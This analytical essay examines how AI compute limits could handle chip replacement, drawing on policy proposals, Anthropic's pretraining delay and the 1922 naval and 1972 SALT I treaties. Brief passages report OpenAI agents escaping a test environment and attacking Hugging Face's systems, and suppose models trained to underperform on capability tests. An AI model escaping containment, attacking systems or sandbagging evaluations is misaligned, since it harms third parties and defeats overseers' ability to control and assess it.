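The same kind of market could cover data-centre chips. Companies would pay for extra capacity each time they moved to faster chips, and those that retired old chips could sell the permits. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a market for AI with a different purpose, which is to reward efficiency. They argue that the industry's preference for scale over efficiency has pushed academics and smaller companies aside and increased harm to the environment. An arms-control agreement would have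 to use such a market more carefully, because a rich country could buy up permits and prepare to take the lead without breaking the rules.

Critics of Plan A say that keeping track of chips would create a surveillance state. Alexander compares the rules to those for addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections but which most people barely notice. He guesses that the rules would raise the price of AI chips by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year. The comparison fits data-centre chips better than phones, because a permit for capacity in use would require some record of what ordinary people own, and the rules for data centres do not.

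### A limit on additional gigawatts

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a 2026 post on the venture capitalist Albert Wenger's blog Continuations, makes the much simpler proposal that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of additional data centres they build. The post argues that AI systems able to improve themselves will need huge additions of capacity, so even a coarse limit would delay them significantly. It also argues that companies would benefit, since their customers have yet to absorb what current models can do and no company can risk slowing down alone.

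According to the post, the main objection is likely to be mistrust between the two governments, and it offers nuclear inspections as an answer. Countries would declare data centres of a gigawatt or more, which are visible to satellites and give off unmistakable heat. Inspectors would visit them and keep accounts of processors and memory, much as nuclear inspectors do for nuclear material.

The proposed limit covers only additional gigawatts, so companies can still put new chips into their existing data centres. Each gigawatt switched from H100s to Rubin chips adds as much 16-bit capacity as another 1.2 gigawatts of H100 data centres, without counting towards the limit.

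The limit would still slow growth sharply. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, the rate Epoch AI found, steady replacement would multiply the capacity of existing sites by about five in five years, compared with more than 240 if capacity tripled every year. The proposal's claim of a significant delay is reasonable on these figures, though capacity would keep rising.

Companies could gain more by converting ordinary data centres to AI, since that adds no gigawatts either. The post does not say whether a company that closes an old site may build a new one of the same power. If so, the company could move from a cramped, air-cooled site to one designed for the newest racks.

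The limit's effect would also depend heavily on the date from which "additional" is counted. Companies would have a strong reason to connect as much power as possible before then, even to empty halls, and fill those halls later with better chips. Amazon's stored GB300 racks could replace older hardware at existing sites. None of this would break the limit, but inspectors would see it if they kept the accounts of processors that the post recommends.

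Under the post's proposal, other countries could build more gigawatts of data centres to serve their own populations. American and Chinese companies could then expand abroad unless the agreement counted data centres by owner as well as by location. China would have another reason to object to unrestricted chip replacement at existing sites, because the United States has far more AI computing capacity today and American companies can buy Nvidia's newest chips, which US rules keep from Chinese buyers.

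## Limits on training runs and on how companies divide their compute

Scher and colleagues can leave the number of chips at declared sites uncapped because their draft instead limits the computation, or compute, used in each training run. Computation can't be retired like a chip, because once a chip has performed an operation, there is no old unit to exchange for a new one. The problem of replacement still arises when a run fails, a developer changes its plans, an old model gets more training, or chips move from one kind of work to another.

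### What it means to replace a training run

Suppose a law limits each training run to 10²⁴ FLOP, and a run fails permanently after using 60% of that. If the limit covers every operation the developer performed, only 4 × 10²³ FLOP remain, too few to repeat the run. If it covers only the operations that went into the finished model, the developer can start again, for a total of 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The second reading is fairer, but it gives developers a motive to call an experiment a failure. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so after most faults they lose only the work done since the last copy. A rule could let them restart from that copy and exclude from the count only the operations lost since it was saved.

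Swapping one run for another is simpler. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and requires neither for smaller ones. These thresholds limit the size of a run, not the number of runs, so a developer who drops an approved run gets no credit for it and needs none to apply for another.

The number of runs a company can do then depends on its supply of chips. At 400 trillion operations a second each, 100,000 H100s finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, so they could do some 1,260 runs a year. The same number of GB300 chips would take less than three hours per run and could do more than 3,100 a year. A yearly FLOP budget would prevent this increase. It would also make swaps matter because, unless unused allowances lapsed, a company could cancel runs and save their allowance for one very large effort.

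Further training of an existing model needs its own limit. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, stop, and begin a new run from the finished model. After five such runs, the model would have received 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although no single run would have crossed the threshold.

Counting all the compute ever used to train a model would close that gap, but it works badly for existing models. Training the largest had taken about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the draft appeared. A cumulative limit would prevent any further training of these models, even to correct a fault, while a limit per run would allow almost another 10²⁴ FLOP each time.

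The draft therefore has a separate limit on post-training. This stage follows a model's first long pass through its training text (pretraining) and teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into an AI that matches the best human AI researchers.

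### Whether the thresholds are too low

Scher and colleagues set the thresholds low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and they consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low.

One reader objected online that the draft was too strict in letting an owner run only 16 H100s without monitoring. The reader calculated that these chips, at half their peak speed, would need about 1,980 years to match the largest existing training run. Runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader argued, so smaller ones should be legal. Allowing for algorithms ten times as good and a margin of 50 years, the reader arrived at a limit of 64 H100s.

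One of the draft's authors replied that the difference between 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP explained most of the disagreement. The author also suggested using 8-bit arithmetic in the calculation, which halves the time. One commenter pointed out that 16 chips have too little memory for a frontier run anyway, while another pointed out that algorithms had improved more than tenfold over the past 50 years.

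The margin of safety is smaller than the 500-fold gap between the threshold and the largest training run suggests. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues place near the 2025 frontier, used about four and five times the permitted training compute, respectively. If better algorithms and data cut the compute needed to a fifth, a developer could legally train a model as good as gpt-oss-120B.

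The reader's case would be stronger if algorithms did not improve. The draft tries to prevent improvement by restricting research, and it lets governments change the thresholds later. Without those provisions, a cap set at a fixed number of FLOP would weaken over time, as would a cap set at a fixed number of chips, because each FLOP or chip would achieve more every year.

### A fixed share of a growing fleet

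The AI Futures Project considers how a company uses all its chips rather than looking at single training runs. Under one of its August 2026 options for the United States, a frontier company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for transparent safety research, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable.

"Transparent" means the company publishes its code and results, with exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's design. A company that used this share for other research would pay for all of it and give the benefit to its competitors. The proposal would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the arrangement seemed to work. Some leakage is still likely, and the project's modelling assumes that the safety work speeds up capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would.

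These limits are percentages, so they don't cap a company's total compute. For the company with 100,000 H100s, 5% is equivalent to 5,000 H100s. If it replaces two-thirds of its chips with GB300s, one for one, its fleet will be equivalent to 200,000 H100s, and 5% of that to 10,000. The company will have doubled the compute it uses for more capable models without breaking the rule. In 60 days, that is enough for a training run twenty times as large as any that Scher and colleagues would permit.

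A newer proposal from the same organisation, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), has the same feature. It would cap capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. In their illustrative company, capabilities research takes 64% of compute before the cap. Larsen and Dean estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover.

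The table shows how long a fleet growing at different rates would take to give that research as much compute as it had before the rule. The fastest rate is that of the world's total AI chip capacity, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, a report on the Croatian technology site Bug. The slower rates are those that one-for-one replacement allows after the first round of upgrades.

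| Growth of the fleet | Share cut from 64% to 15% | Share cut from 64% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 62% a year | 3.0 years | 5.3 years |
| 36% a year | 4.7 years | 8.3 years |

However, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. A company that gives up a large share of its compute therefore loses a smaller share of its progress, and doubling its fleet under a fixed share less than doubles its progress.

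A drafter could avoid the problem with an absolute limit, for example in H100-equivalent hours a month, and the AI Futures Project lists absolute limits among the possible designs. Its August text relies instead on testing the models and raising the required shares if capabilities grow too fast. Testing would detect the effect of faster chips only after capabilities had grown. A company might also train its models to do badly on the tests, though the project thinks auditors could probably detect this.

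Retired chips can also distort the shares. Larsen and Dean convert all chips to a common unit, so a change to faster ones would show up in a company's figures. But their example also counts idle machines in the total, including spares and new racks not yet switched on. If an owner buys 100,000 GB300s and leaves its 100,000 old H100s in place but turned off, the total is 350,000 H100-equivalents instead of 250,000, and a 15% cap allows 52,500 for capabilities research instead of 37,500. The owner can do even more of this research by moving the old chips somewhere auditors do not look and using them there. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, describes forbidden work on unmonitored compute as a way around almost any limit on AI research.

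Another of the August options would let companies use AI for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This is a replacement clause with a minimum age, since companies could switch to each new model once it was nine months old. The rule would slow progress most if AI had begun to improve itself quickly, because models trained nine months apart would then differ greatly. But it doesn't limit the number of copies, so a company that doubled its chips could run twice as many copies of the models that were old enough.

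### Work stored up for later

The simplest August option is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers or leave it idle. The AI Futures Project itself warns that companies might generate data early and keep it for later use. Developers increasingly train models on text and solved problems that other models have written. A company that expected a pause could use its chips to produce this material beforehand, store it, and train on it as soon as the pause ended. This would be similar to an owner under a chip cap storing racks in a warehouse, except that the data take up almost no room and draw no power.

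Companies could also get training data from their work for customers during the pause. An outside firm might pay for a model's output, select the best of it and sell it back. The project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on customers' data or anything else they retain from serving customers. Neither promise covers data that a company made for itself before the pause. A rule could count the computation used to make such data towards the next training run, but auditors would need records from before the rule existed.

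Researchers can also keep finding better algorithms while a limit forbids their use, and a company that later breaks the limit can apply them all at once. Larsen and colleagues raise this objection to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. On 22 November 2026 he called for common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He gave no figure or starting date.

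The advantage of a perplexity limit over a limit in FLOP or chips is that it applies to the result, so neither faster hardware nor better algorithms loosen it. But developers can manipulate it. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is. The limit also doesn't restrict post-training. They still support the proposal, because progress that builds up under the limit does net harm only if the rush after it is lifted outweighs the time gained, and governments might lift it slowly or never.

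They acknowledge that their preferred policy would also let companies build up compute that could later go to capabilities research. A company under a 15% cap could move its chips back to that research quickly, without new deliveries or construction. Raising the share from 15% to 64% would multiply the compute for capabilities research by 4.3. If the company's fleet had also grown by 62% a year for three years under the cap, that research would have 18 times as much compute as on the cap's first day.

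### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay of its next model is a real example of a pause without a limit on hardware. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that it had put off pretraining the model from November until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. No incident had prompted the decision, but the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the internal settings that a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend).

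Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and will again delay pretraining its next AI model if the improvements are not ready in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

A few months earlier, in July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

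Outsiders cannot confirm how much Anthropic's delay changed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. The post still argues that something changed, because Anthropic had already told investors in an October filing that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, and a false filing carries legal risk. In the LessWrong comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether the company might spend the time and compute on post-training models it had just finished pretraining. Another expected an employee to expose such a trick.

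Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, even if Anthropic keeps strictly to it. The main assumption is that research and development continue during the delay. Staff can keep running experiments, improving algorithms and using existing models, so when the large run starts it can presumably use better methods than it would have in November. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the postponement.

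Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgements can be right, because losing six weeks may remove a good part of a company's lead over a rival while hardly changing when anyone builds a dangerous system.

A waiting period has a larger effect in the same model. Anthropic will try out a rule that it may not use a new frontier model for capabilities research until 14 days after training ends, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that the 14-day rule, if it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, on the generous assumption that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. Both estimates are medians of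 very wide ranges.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, looked further ahead, to superintelligence. They found that the 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126 days. They used the same AI Futures Project model, so their result is not independent support. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

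Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Delaying a training run leaves a company free to buy and install chips, and faster chips can make up the lost time. Suppose a company postpones an 18-week training run by six weeks and uses those weeks to replace a third of its H100s with GB300s. Its capacity rises by half, the run takes 12 weeks, and the model is ready on the original date.

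## Arms treaties: battleships in 1922 and missile launchers in 1972

No government has yet enforced a limit on how many AI chips a company or country may own, but governments have capped other equipment that kept getting more powerful. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, and the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 limited American and Soviet nuclear missile launchers. Both contain detailed replacement clauses. The naval treaty measured ships by weight and set the dates when replacement could begin. The missile agreement counted launchers and left each side largely free to choose which missiles to put in them.

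### Battleships limited by weight

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington treaty on 6 February 1922 (US State Department, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). It covered capital ships, defined as warships, other than aircraft carriers, that weighed more than 10,000 tons or carried guns with a calibre above 8 inches. Each country could keep the ships the treaty listed by name. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of almost all their others, including those still under construction. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025) puts the total to be scrapped at more than 1.6 million tons.

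After that, a country could build a capital ship only as a replacement. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and each country had a limit on the total tonnage of its replacement ships.

| Country | Capital ships kept in 1922 | Limit on replacement tonnage | Ships of 35,000 tons within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 15 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 9 |
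| France | 10 | 175,000 | 5 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 5 |

A limit on total weight works like a cap on TPP, because a heavier new ship uses up the allowance of more than one old ship. Britain, for example, could build two 35,000-ton ships straight away, but had to dispose of four older ships, totalling 91,500 tons, when the new ones were completed. Countries above their limits did not have to come down at once. Britain's listed ships weighed 580,450 tons, and it could keep the excess until replacement brought the total down to its limit of 525,000 tons.

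Weight is an imperfect measure of a warship's power, as TPP is of a chip's. The treaty also limited guns to 16 inches and scheduled a conference after eight years to consider changes in view of "possible technical and scientific developments".

### When a replacement could begin

The treaty let a country replace a capital ship 20 years after its completion. Builders could lay the new ship's keel, the first part of its structure, when the old ship was 17. The treaty's schedules allowed three years for construction, so the new ship would be ready as the old one turned 20.

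Ships built together reach the minimum replacement age of 20 together, so a minimum age alone does not prevent a rush of replacements. The treaty therefore barred almost all new keels until November 1931 and then set a timetable for each navy. In the official text from Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (1924), the American schedule has two keels laid in 1931, two in 1932 and one in 1933, and continues to the fifteenth in 1939. The first two new ships would enter service in 1934, and three old ones would be retired that year.

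A rush is more likely with AI chips, since companies buy them in very large batches. Suppose a company installed 100,000 chips in 2026 under a clause with a minimum age of four years. It could replace them all in 2030, and if chips improved by 36% a year, its capacity would rise to 3.4 times the starting level. A timetable that let it replace only 25,000 chips a year would limit its capacity in 2030 to 1.6 times the starting level.

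Governments also had to tell one another which ship they meant to replace, when they authorised the new one and when they laid its keel. They gave its planned weight and dimensions, and then the actual figures once it was finished. Rivals therefore had about three years' warning between the laying of the keel and the ship's completion.

Leaving the treaty was also slow, because a country had to give two years' notice and the treaty could not end before 31 December 1936. A government that waited for the treaty to end before laying a keel would have finished a battleship about five years after giving notice.

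The rules set no start date for designing a ship or making its guns and armour, so a navy could have all of these ready on the day it was allowed to lay the keel. It would still have needed three years in a shipyard to build the ship. An owner with GB300 racks in storage and an empty hall with power needs only weeks to install them, so a start date for AI hardware would do little unless it applied to the slow stages, construction and the power connection.

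### Old ships, lost ships and rebuilt ships

The owner had to start disabling the old ship no later than the day its successor was complete, and to finish within six months. The work included removing the guns, ammunition, aiming instruments and radio, plus either the engines or the side armour and conning tower. Within 18 months the owner had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it into a target for gunnery practice.

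A navy could have tried to keep both ships by leaving the new one almost finished, so the treaty set a second deadline. If the new ship was late, work on disabling the old one had to begin within four years of laying the new keel.

The treaty also barred countries from giving or selling a warship to a foreign navy. A one-for-one rule for chips needs a similar ban, or the old chips can keep running under another owner.

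Two other articles dealt with ships outside the count. In peacetime, nobody could prepare merchant ships to carry weapons, except by stiffening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. A country at war could not take over warships that its yards were building for another country. A chip agreement would face similar risks from ordinary data centres with power and cooling ready for AI racks, and from cloud companies that could take back the chips their customers rent.

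A country that lost a ship by accident could replace it immediately, whatever the ship's age. The new ship had to fit within the tonnage limits, and the treaty treated the regular programme as "advanced to that extent", so the country got its next replacement early rather than an extra one. Under the same rule for chips, an owner who replaced a failed unit after one year would use up the replacement due in year four, which would remove much of the motive to report false failures.

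Navies could alter the ships they kept, but only to protect them against aircraft and submarines, and could add no more than 3,000 tons to each. They could not change the side armour or the main guns, although France and Italy had exceptions. Finished ships kept their existing official weights, so the additions apparently did not count towards the national total. Across the 18 American ships, the additions could have reached 54,000 tons, more than the weight of a new battleship. A similar rule for chips would let an owner make an old server more secure but not add memory to it.

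The treaty has a much looser replacement clause for naval bases. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to strengthen their bases in parts of the Pacific, but they could replace worn-out weapons and equipment "as is customary" in peacetime. The text does not require the new equipment to match the old, so a modern gun could presumably replace an obsolete one.

### Cruisers, and the London treaty of 1930

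Under the Washington treaty, a country could build as many cruisers and other smaller warships as it liked, provided none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches.

The same five countries signed a second treaty in London in April 1930, and its text, NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, indicates that building had moved to cruisers. The United States planned to have 15 cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches by 1935, totalling 150,000 tons. That is 10,000 tons each, the most the Washington treaty allowed. The new limits on ships and total tonnage in this class average between 9,000 and 10,000 tons per ship for each of the three largest navies. Navies might have built many cruisers anyway, but the Washington limit evidently shaped their size.

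The London treaty closed this gap for the United States, Britain and Japan by setting total tonnages for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It also set a minimum age at which each ship could be replaced. This was 13 years for submarines, 12 or 16 for small surface ships and 16 or 20 for larger ones, depending on when construction began. Builders could lay a replacement's keel two or three years before the old ship reached that age.

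The treaty let a country transfer tonnage between destroyers and cruisers with smaller guns, up to 10% of the receiving category's limit. The United States could also give up any of its last three large-gun cruisers and build 15,166 tons of cruisers with smaller guns for each one. In letters exchanged soon afterwards, the three governments confirmed that a cruiser's replacement had to belong to the same gun class. The treaty also extended the definition of an aircraft carrier to include carriers of 10,000 tons or less, which had previously gone uncounted.

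Countries outside the agreement could still build freely. If their new ships threatened one of the three navies, that navy could exceed its limits after notifying the other two, which could then expand in proportion. An agreement on chips between the United States and China would need to address the same problem.

The London treaty barred the five countries from starting replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936, except to replace ships lost in accidents. France and Italy could still build the ships that the Washington treaty had allowed them to start in 1927 and 1929. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed to take nine more ships out of service. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, so the treaty ended two years later.

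As a result, the three largest navies never used the timetable for 1931 to 1942. Apart from two ships that Britain could begin in 1922, they were not allowed to start a battleship for about 15 years unless they lost one. The case is good evidence that governments can agree on exact start dates and retirement deadlines and accept a long halt in building. The American, British and Japanese navies replaced no battleships under the 20-year rule, so the case is weak evidence on how a minimum age works.

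The suspension also delayed replacements without cancelling them, since under the London treaty a country does not lose its right to replace a ship by waiting. By the end of 1936 the United States had missed the dates for laying ten of its 15 keels, and the treaty's rules would have allowed it to start all ten once the suspension ended. A chip clause that carries unused allowances forward would permit a similar jump in replacements, and it could happen much faster.

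### Trading old missile launchers for new ones

The SALT I Interim Agreement counted launchers, the underground silos and submarine tubes that hold missiles ready to fire. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, for five years. Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as a "holding action" that gave the two sides time to negotiate a more complete agreement.

The *Interim Agreement* (1972), available from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), barred both sides from starting to build fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. Each side could add some launchers on submarines, but only by giving up an equal number of older launchers. The table combines the agreement's limits with silo numbers from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

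| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos at the freeze | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers without any trade | 656 | 740 |
| Maximum submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Older launchers to give up for the maximum | 54 | 210 |
| Maximum modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

Only launchers for ICBMs of types deployed before 1964 and launchers on older submarines qualified for the trade. Each trade kept the total number of launchers the same but replaced an old launcher with a modern one. The United States gave up very little in its first trades. According to FAS's *Taunting Pandora* (1984), it dismantled six Polaris submarines to make room for its first four Trident submarines, but it had already stopped using the six to launch missiles. A chip owner gains in the same way by retiring broken or idle chips to make room for new ones.

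The two sides also agreed to observe the limits from the day they signed, although the agreement did not enter into force until October. This reduced the opportunity for a last-minute rush to build, but each side could still finish silos already under construction.

Article IV allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles and launchers. Two rules limited the size of what they could install. The first barred them from increasing a silo's dimensions by more than 10–15%. This still allowed up to 52% more volume, if a silo became 15% wider and 15% deeper. The next treaty, SALT II, limits the increase in volume itself to 32% (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*), which corresponds to a silo 15% wider and no deeper.

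The second rule barred both countries from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the two countries never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The United States declared that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the biggest existing light ICBM as heavy. The Soviet Union rejected that definition, and later replaced many of its light SS-11 missiles with the larger SS-19.

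A State Department report, reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), concluded that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critical account in the CIA's files, calls the missile "an obvious circumvention". The State Department's reading fits the text better, because a definition announced by one side did not bind the other. SALT II later separated light missiles from heavy ones by their weight at launch and the weight they could carry. The Moratorium Act does not define "upgrading", which could lead to a similar dispute.

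### More warheads on the same number of launchers

The Interim Agreement did not limit the number of warheads on a missile. By 1972 the United States was already installing missiles with several warheads, known as MIRVs, that could each hit a different target. The Minuteman III carried three and the submarine-launched Poseidon up to ten, according to the Naval Submarine League. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974.

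Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, reconstructs the Soviet ICBM force from archives. By his count, the force had 1,416 ICBMs, excluding the oldest types, in every year from 1976 to 1979. In 1976, 204 of these missiles carried about 1,270 independently aimed warheads. By 1978–79, almost 500 missiles carried more than 3,000 of them.

The Soviet Union replaced about 35% of its 1,416 missiles, one for one, with new ones that carried roughly six warheads each, so k was high, at about six. If each remaining missile carried one warhead, the formula 1 + r(k − 1) gives 1 + 0.35 × 5, or about 2.8 times as many warheads on the same number of missiles.

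Total strategic warheads, including those on bombers, rose more slowly. Between mid-1972 and January 1979, the US total rose from 5,700 to 9,200 and the Soviet total from 2,500 to 5,000, according to Pentagon estimates collected by FAS.

Counting warheads or megatons would also have missed some of the improvements in Soviet missiles. The most common version of the SS-9 carried a single 20-megaton warhead. The main early version of its successor, the SS-18, carried eight smaller warheads with a combined power of 5.6 megatons. Total explosive power fell sharply, but the number of targets that one missile could attack rose eightfold. Neither measure would have captured the improvement in accuracy. Upgraded missiles tested from 1977 had a typical miss distance of about 350–430 metres, compared with 650–700 metres for earlier versions. Most of the changes were to the guidance system and the stage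 that releases the warheads.

American intelligence knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had but was much less sure how good they were. Podvig reports that it estimated the upgraded missiles' miss distance at 220–280 metres. US estimates credited the Soviet force with an ability to destroy American silos that it did not reach until a decade later, in 1991, and then only barely. By then, fear of that ability had helped to justify a large American build-up. A chip agreement that reports only the number of units would leave rivals similarly unsure how capable the chips are, and they might well assume the worst.

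SALT II, signed in 1979, counted the stronger missiles separately. Each side could have at most 1,200 missiles with MIRVs, including at most 820 ICBMs, and the treaty also limited the warheads on each missile. The US Senate never approved SALT II, but both governments promised not to undercut it. By 1983 the Soviet Union had 818 ICBMs with MIRVs, according to FAS, two below the limit.

### The dismantling delay of 1976

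The agreement required each side to start dismantling old launchers when the submarine replacing them began its sea trials. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, settled the details in 1974. The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* (1976) quotes these procedures, which were secret at the time. Dismantling had to be complete within four months of the start of sea trials. Crews had to remove the missiles and launch equipment, then dismantle or destroy the silo's door and launch tube. They had to leave the silo open for six months before filling it with earth, which gave satellites time to photograph it.

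The procedures also set a general test for retirement. A launcher had to be dismantled so that returning it to use would not take substantially less time than building a new one, and so that the other side could detect the attempt. Chips in sealed storage would fail the time requirement, because an owner could reinstall them much faster than a factory could make new ones.

The Soviet Union should have dismantled 51 launchers by about 1 March 1976 but had finished only eight. It admitted the delay as the United States was preparing to complain. It promised to finish by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until then. The State Department later reported that the Soviet Union had kept both commitments.

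According to the CIA, 67 launchers should have been dismantled by October 1976. The agency could confirm that 39 met every requirement, and it judged 20 more essentially finished, with some equipment still on site. Three years later the State Department described the remaining discrepancies as minor, because none of these launchers could fire a missile or be quickly returned to use.

The launchers that were late in March made up less than 2% of all Soviet launchers, so the military effect was small. The remedy is a more useful precedent for a chip clause than the breach. The United States held back the next submarines, which gave the Soviet Union a direct reason to finish dismantling without a fine or a court. A chip regulator could similarly stop an owner from switching on the next batch until it had retired the previous one.

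### How far the treaties restrained anyone

Historians and other analysts disagree about SALT I. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) argues that it spurred the arms race and led to a sizeable build-up. The title comes from Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms-control agency, who warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons out would divert competition towards them. Smith wanted to ban MIRVs, but President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, chose to leave them out of the agreement. They expected MIRVs to restore American superiority and misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would catch up. The country with the best AI chips might likewise insist on free replacement because it expects to gain an advantage.

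FAS, which was campaigning to keep SALT II in force, took a more favourable view in 1984. It credited the limits with making the Soviet Union dismantle more than 200 old ICBM launchers and ten submarines that had carried 160 missiles. It also counted hundreds of older missiles that the Soviet Union removed to make room for new ones, but these are weaker evidence of restraint because any government that modernises its missiles retires some old ones. FAS acknowledged that SALT I had relatively little effect on American forces.

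The effect of the limit depends on what the Soviet Union would have built without it. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American briefing notes in favour of the agreement, estimated that the Soviet Union could have had 80–85 modern submarines and more than 1,000 submarine missiles within five years. The agreement allowed 62 submarines and 950 missiles. But the estimate describes what Soviet shipyards could produce, and the notes concede that the Soviet Union may not have intended to build more ICBMs.

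The two sides of this dispute are partly measuring different things. The agreement did hold down the number of launchers, but each launcher became more powerful. Kieninger's claim that it spurred the race is harder to establish, because the United States had begun testing MIRVs in 1968 and the Soviet Union was developing its own by 1970, before the two countries signed the agreement in 1972.

The naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) judges that the Washington treaty's limits served every party. The treaty allowed Japan far more tonnage than its economy could have supported in an open building race, so it may have restrained the United States and Britain more than Japan. But the two richer countries avoided a damaging quarrel over sea power. On this view, a cap can be worth accepting even for the country that could have built the most.

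### How chips differ from ships and missiles

The Washington treaty did not allow a battleship to be replaced until it was 20 years old, while cloud companies have retired AI chips after eight or nine years. If chips improved by 36% a year, a chip 20 years newer would be about 470 times as fast. A rule on chips has to set a much shorter minimum age, and even that only delays the gain in speed, so preventing the gain requires a limit on capacity. The Washington treaty also had such a limit, because new battleships had to fit within the total tonnage allowed.

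AI chips far outnumber the weapons covered by these treaties. The five navies kept 70 capital ships, few enough for the treaty to list by name. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 4,000 launchers under the Interim Agreement. In January 2026, the world's AI chips had the combined capacity of more than 15 million H100s. There are too many chips for negotiators to set a retirement date for each one, so a clause would have to set dates for whole batches or sites.

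Chips are also far harder to see than battleships or missile silos. A battleship spent about three years in a shipyard, and satellites could photograph an open silo, though the superpowers still argued over coverings. When the Soviet Union hung a large net over a test silo in 1977, the United States objected that it could hide an increase in the silo's size. The Soviet Union objected to the shelters that American crews put over Minuteman silos during modernisation. A data centre is always covered by its roof, and its owner can replace H100s with faster chips without changing the building's outline or power supply. Inspectors could not enforce a replacement clause for chips using satellites alone, and would need access to the halls or to records from inside them.

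## Power plants in the United States and steel mills in China

Regulators of ordinary industry already have the access that chip inspectors would need. They can enter a plant, demand its records and take its owner to court, yet they have struggled to regulate replacement. The US Clean Air Act sets strict standards for new power plants and factories but largely exempts old ones as long as their owners only maintain them, and American courts have argued for decades about what counts as maintenance. China lets a steelmaker build a furnace only if old furnaces close, and the old furnaces' combined capacity must usually exceed that of the new one. China has rewritten these terms three times since 2014.

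### When a repair becomes a modification

The American programme is called New Source Review. Anyone who wants to build a major new source of air pollution must first get a permit and show that the source will have state-of-the-art pollution controls. An existing plant is generally exempt until its owner makes a "modification", which the Clean Air Act defines as "any physical change", or change in how the plant operates, that increases its emissions of a pollutant or adds a new one.

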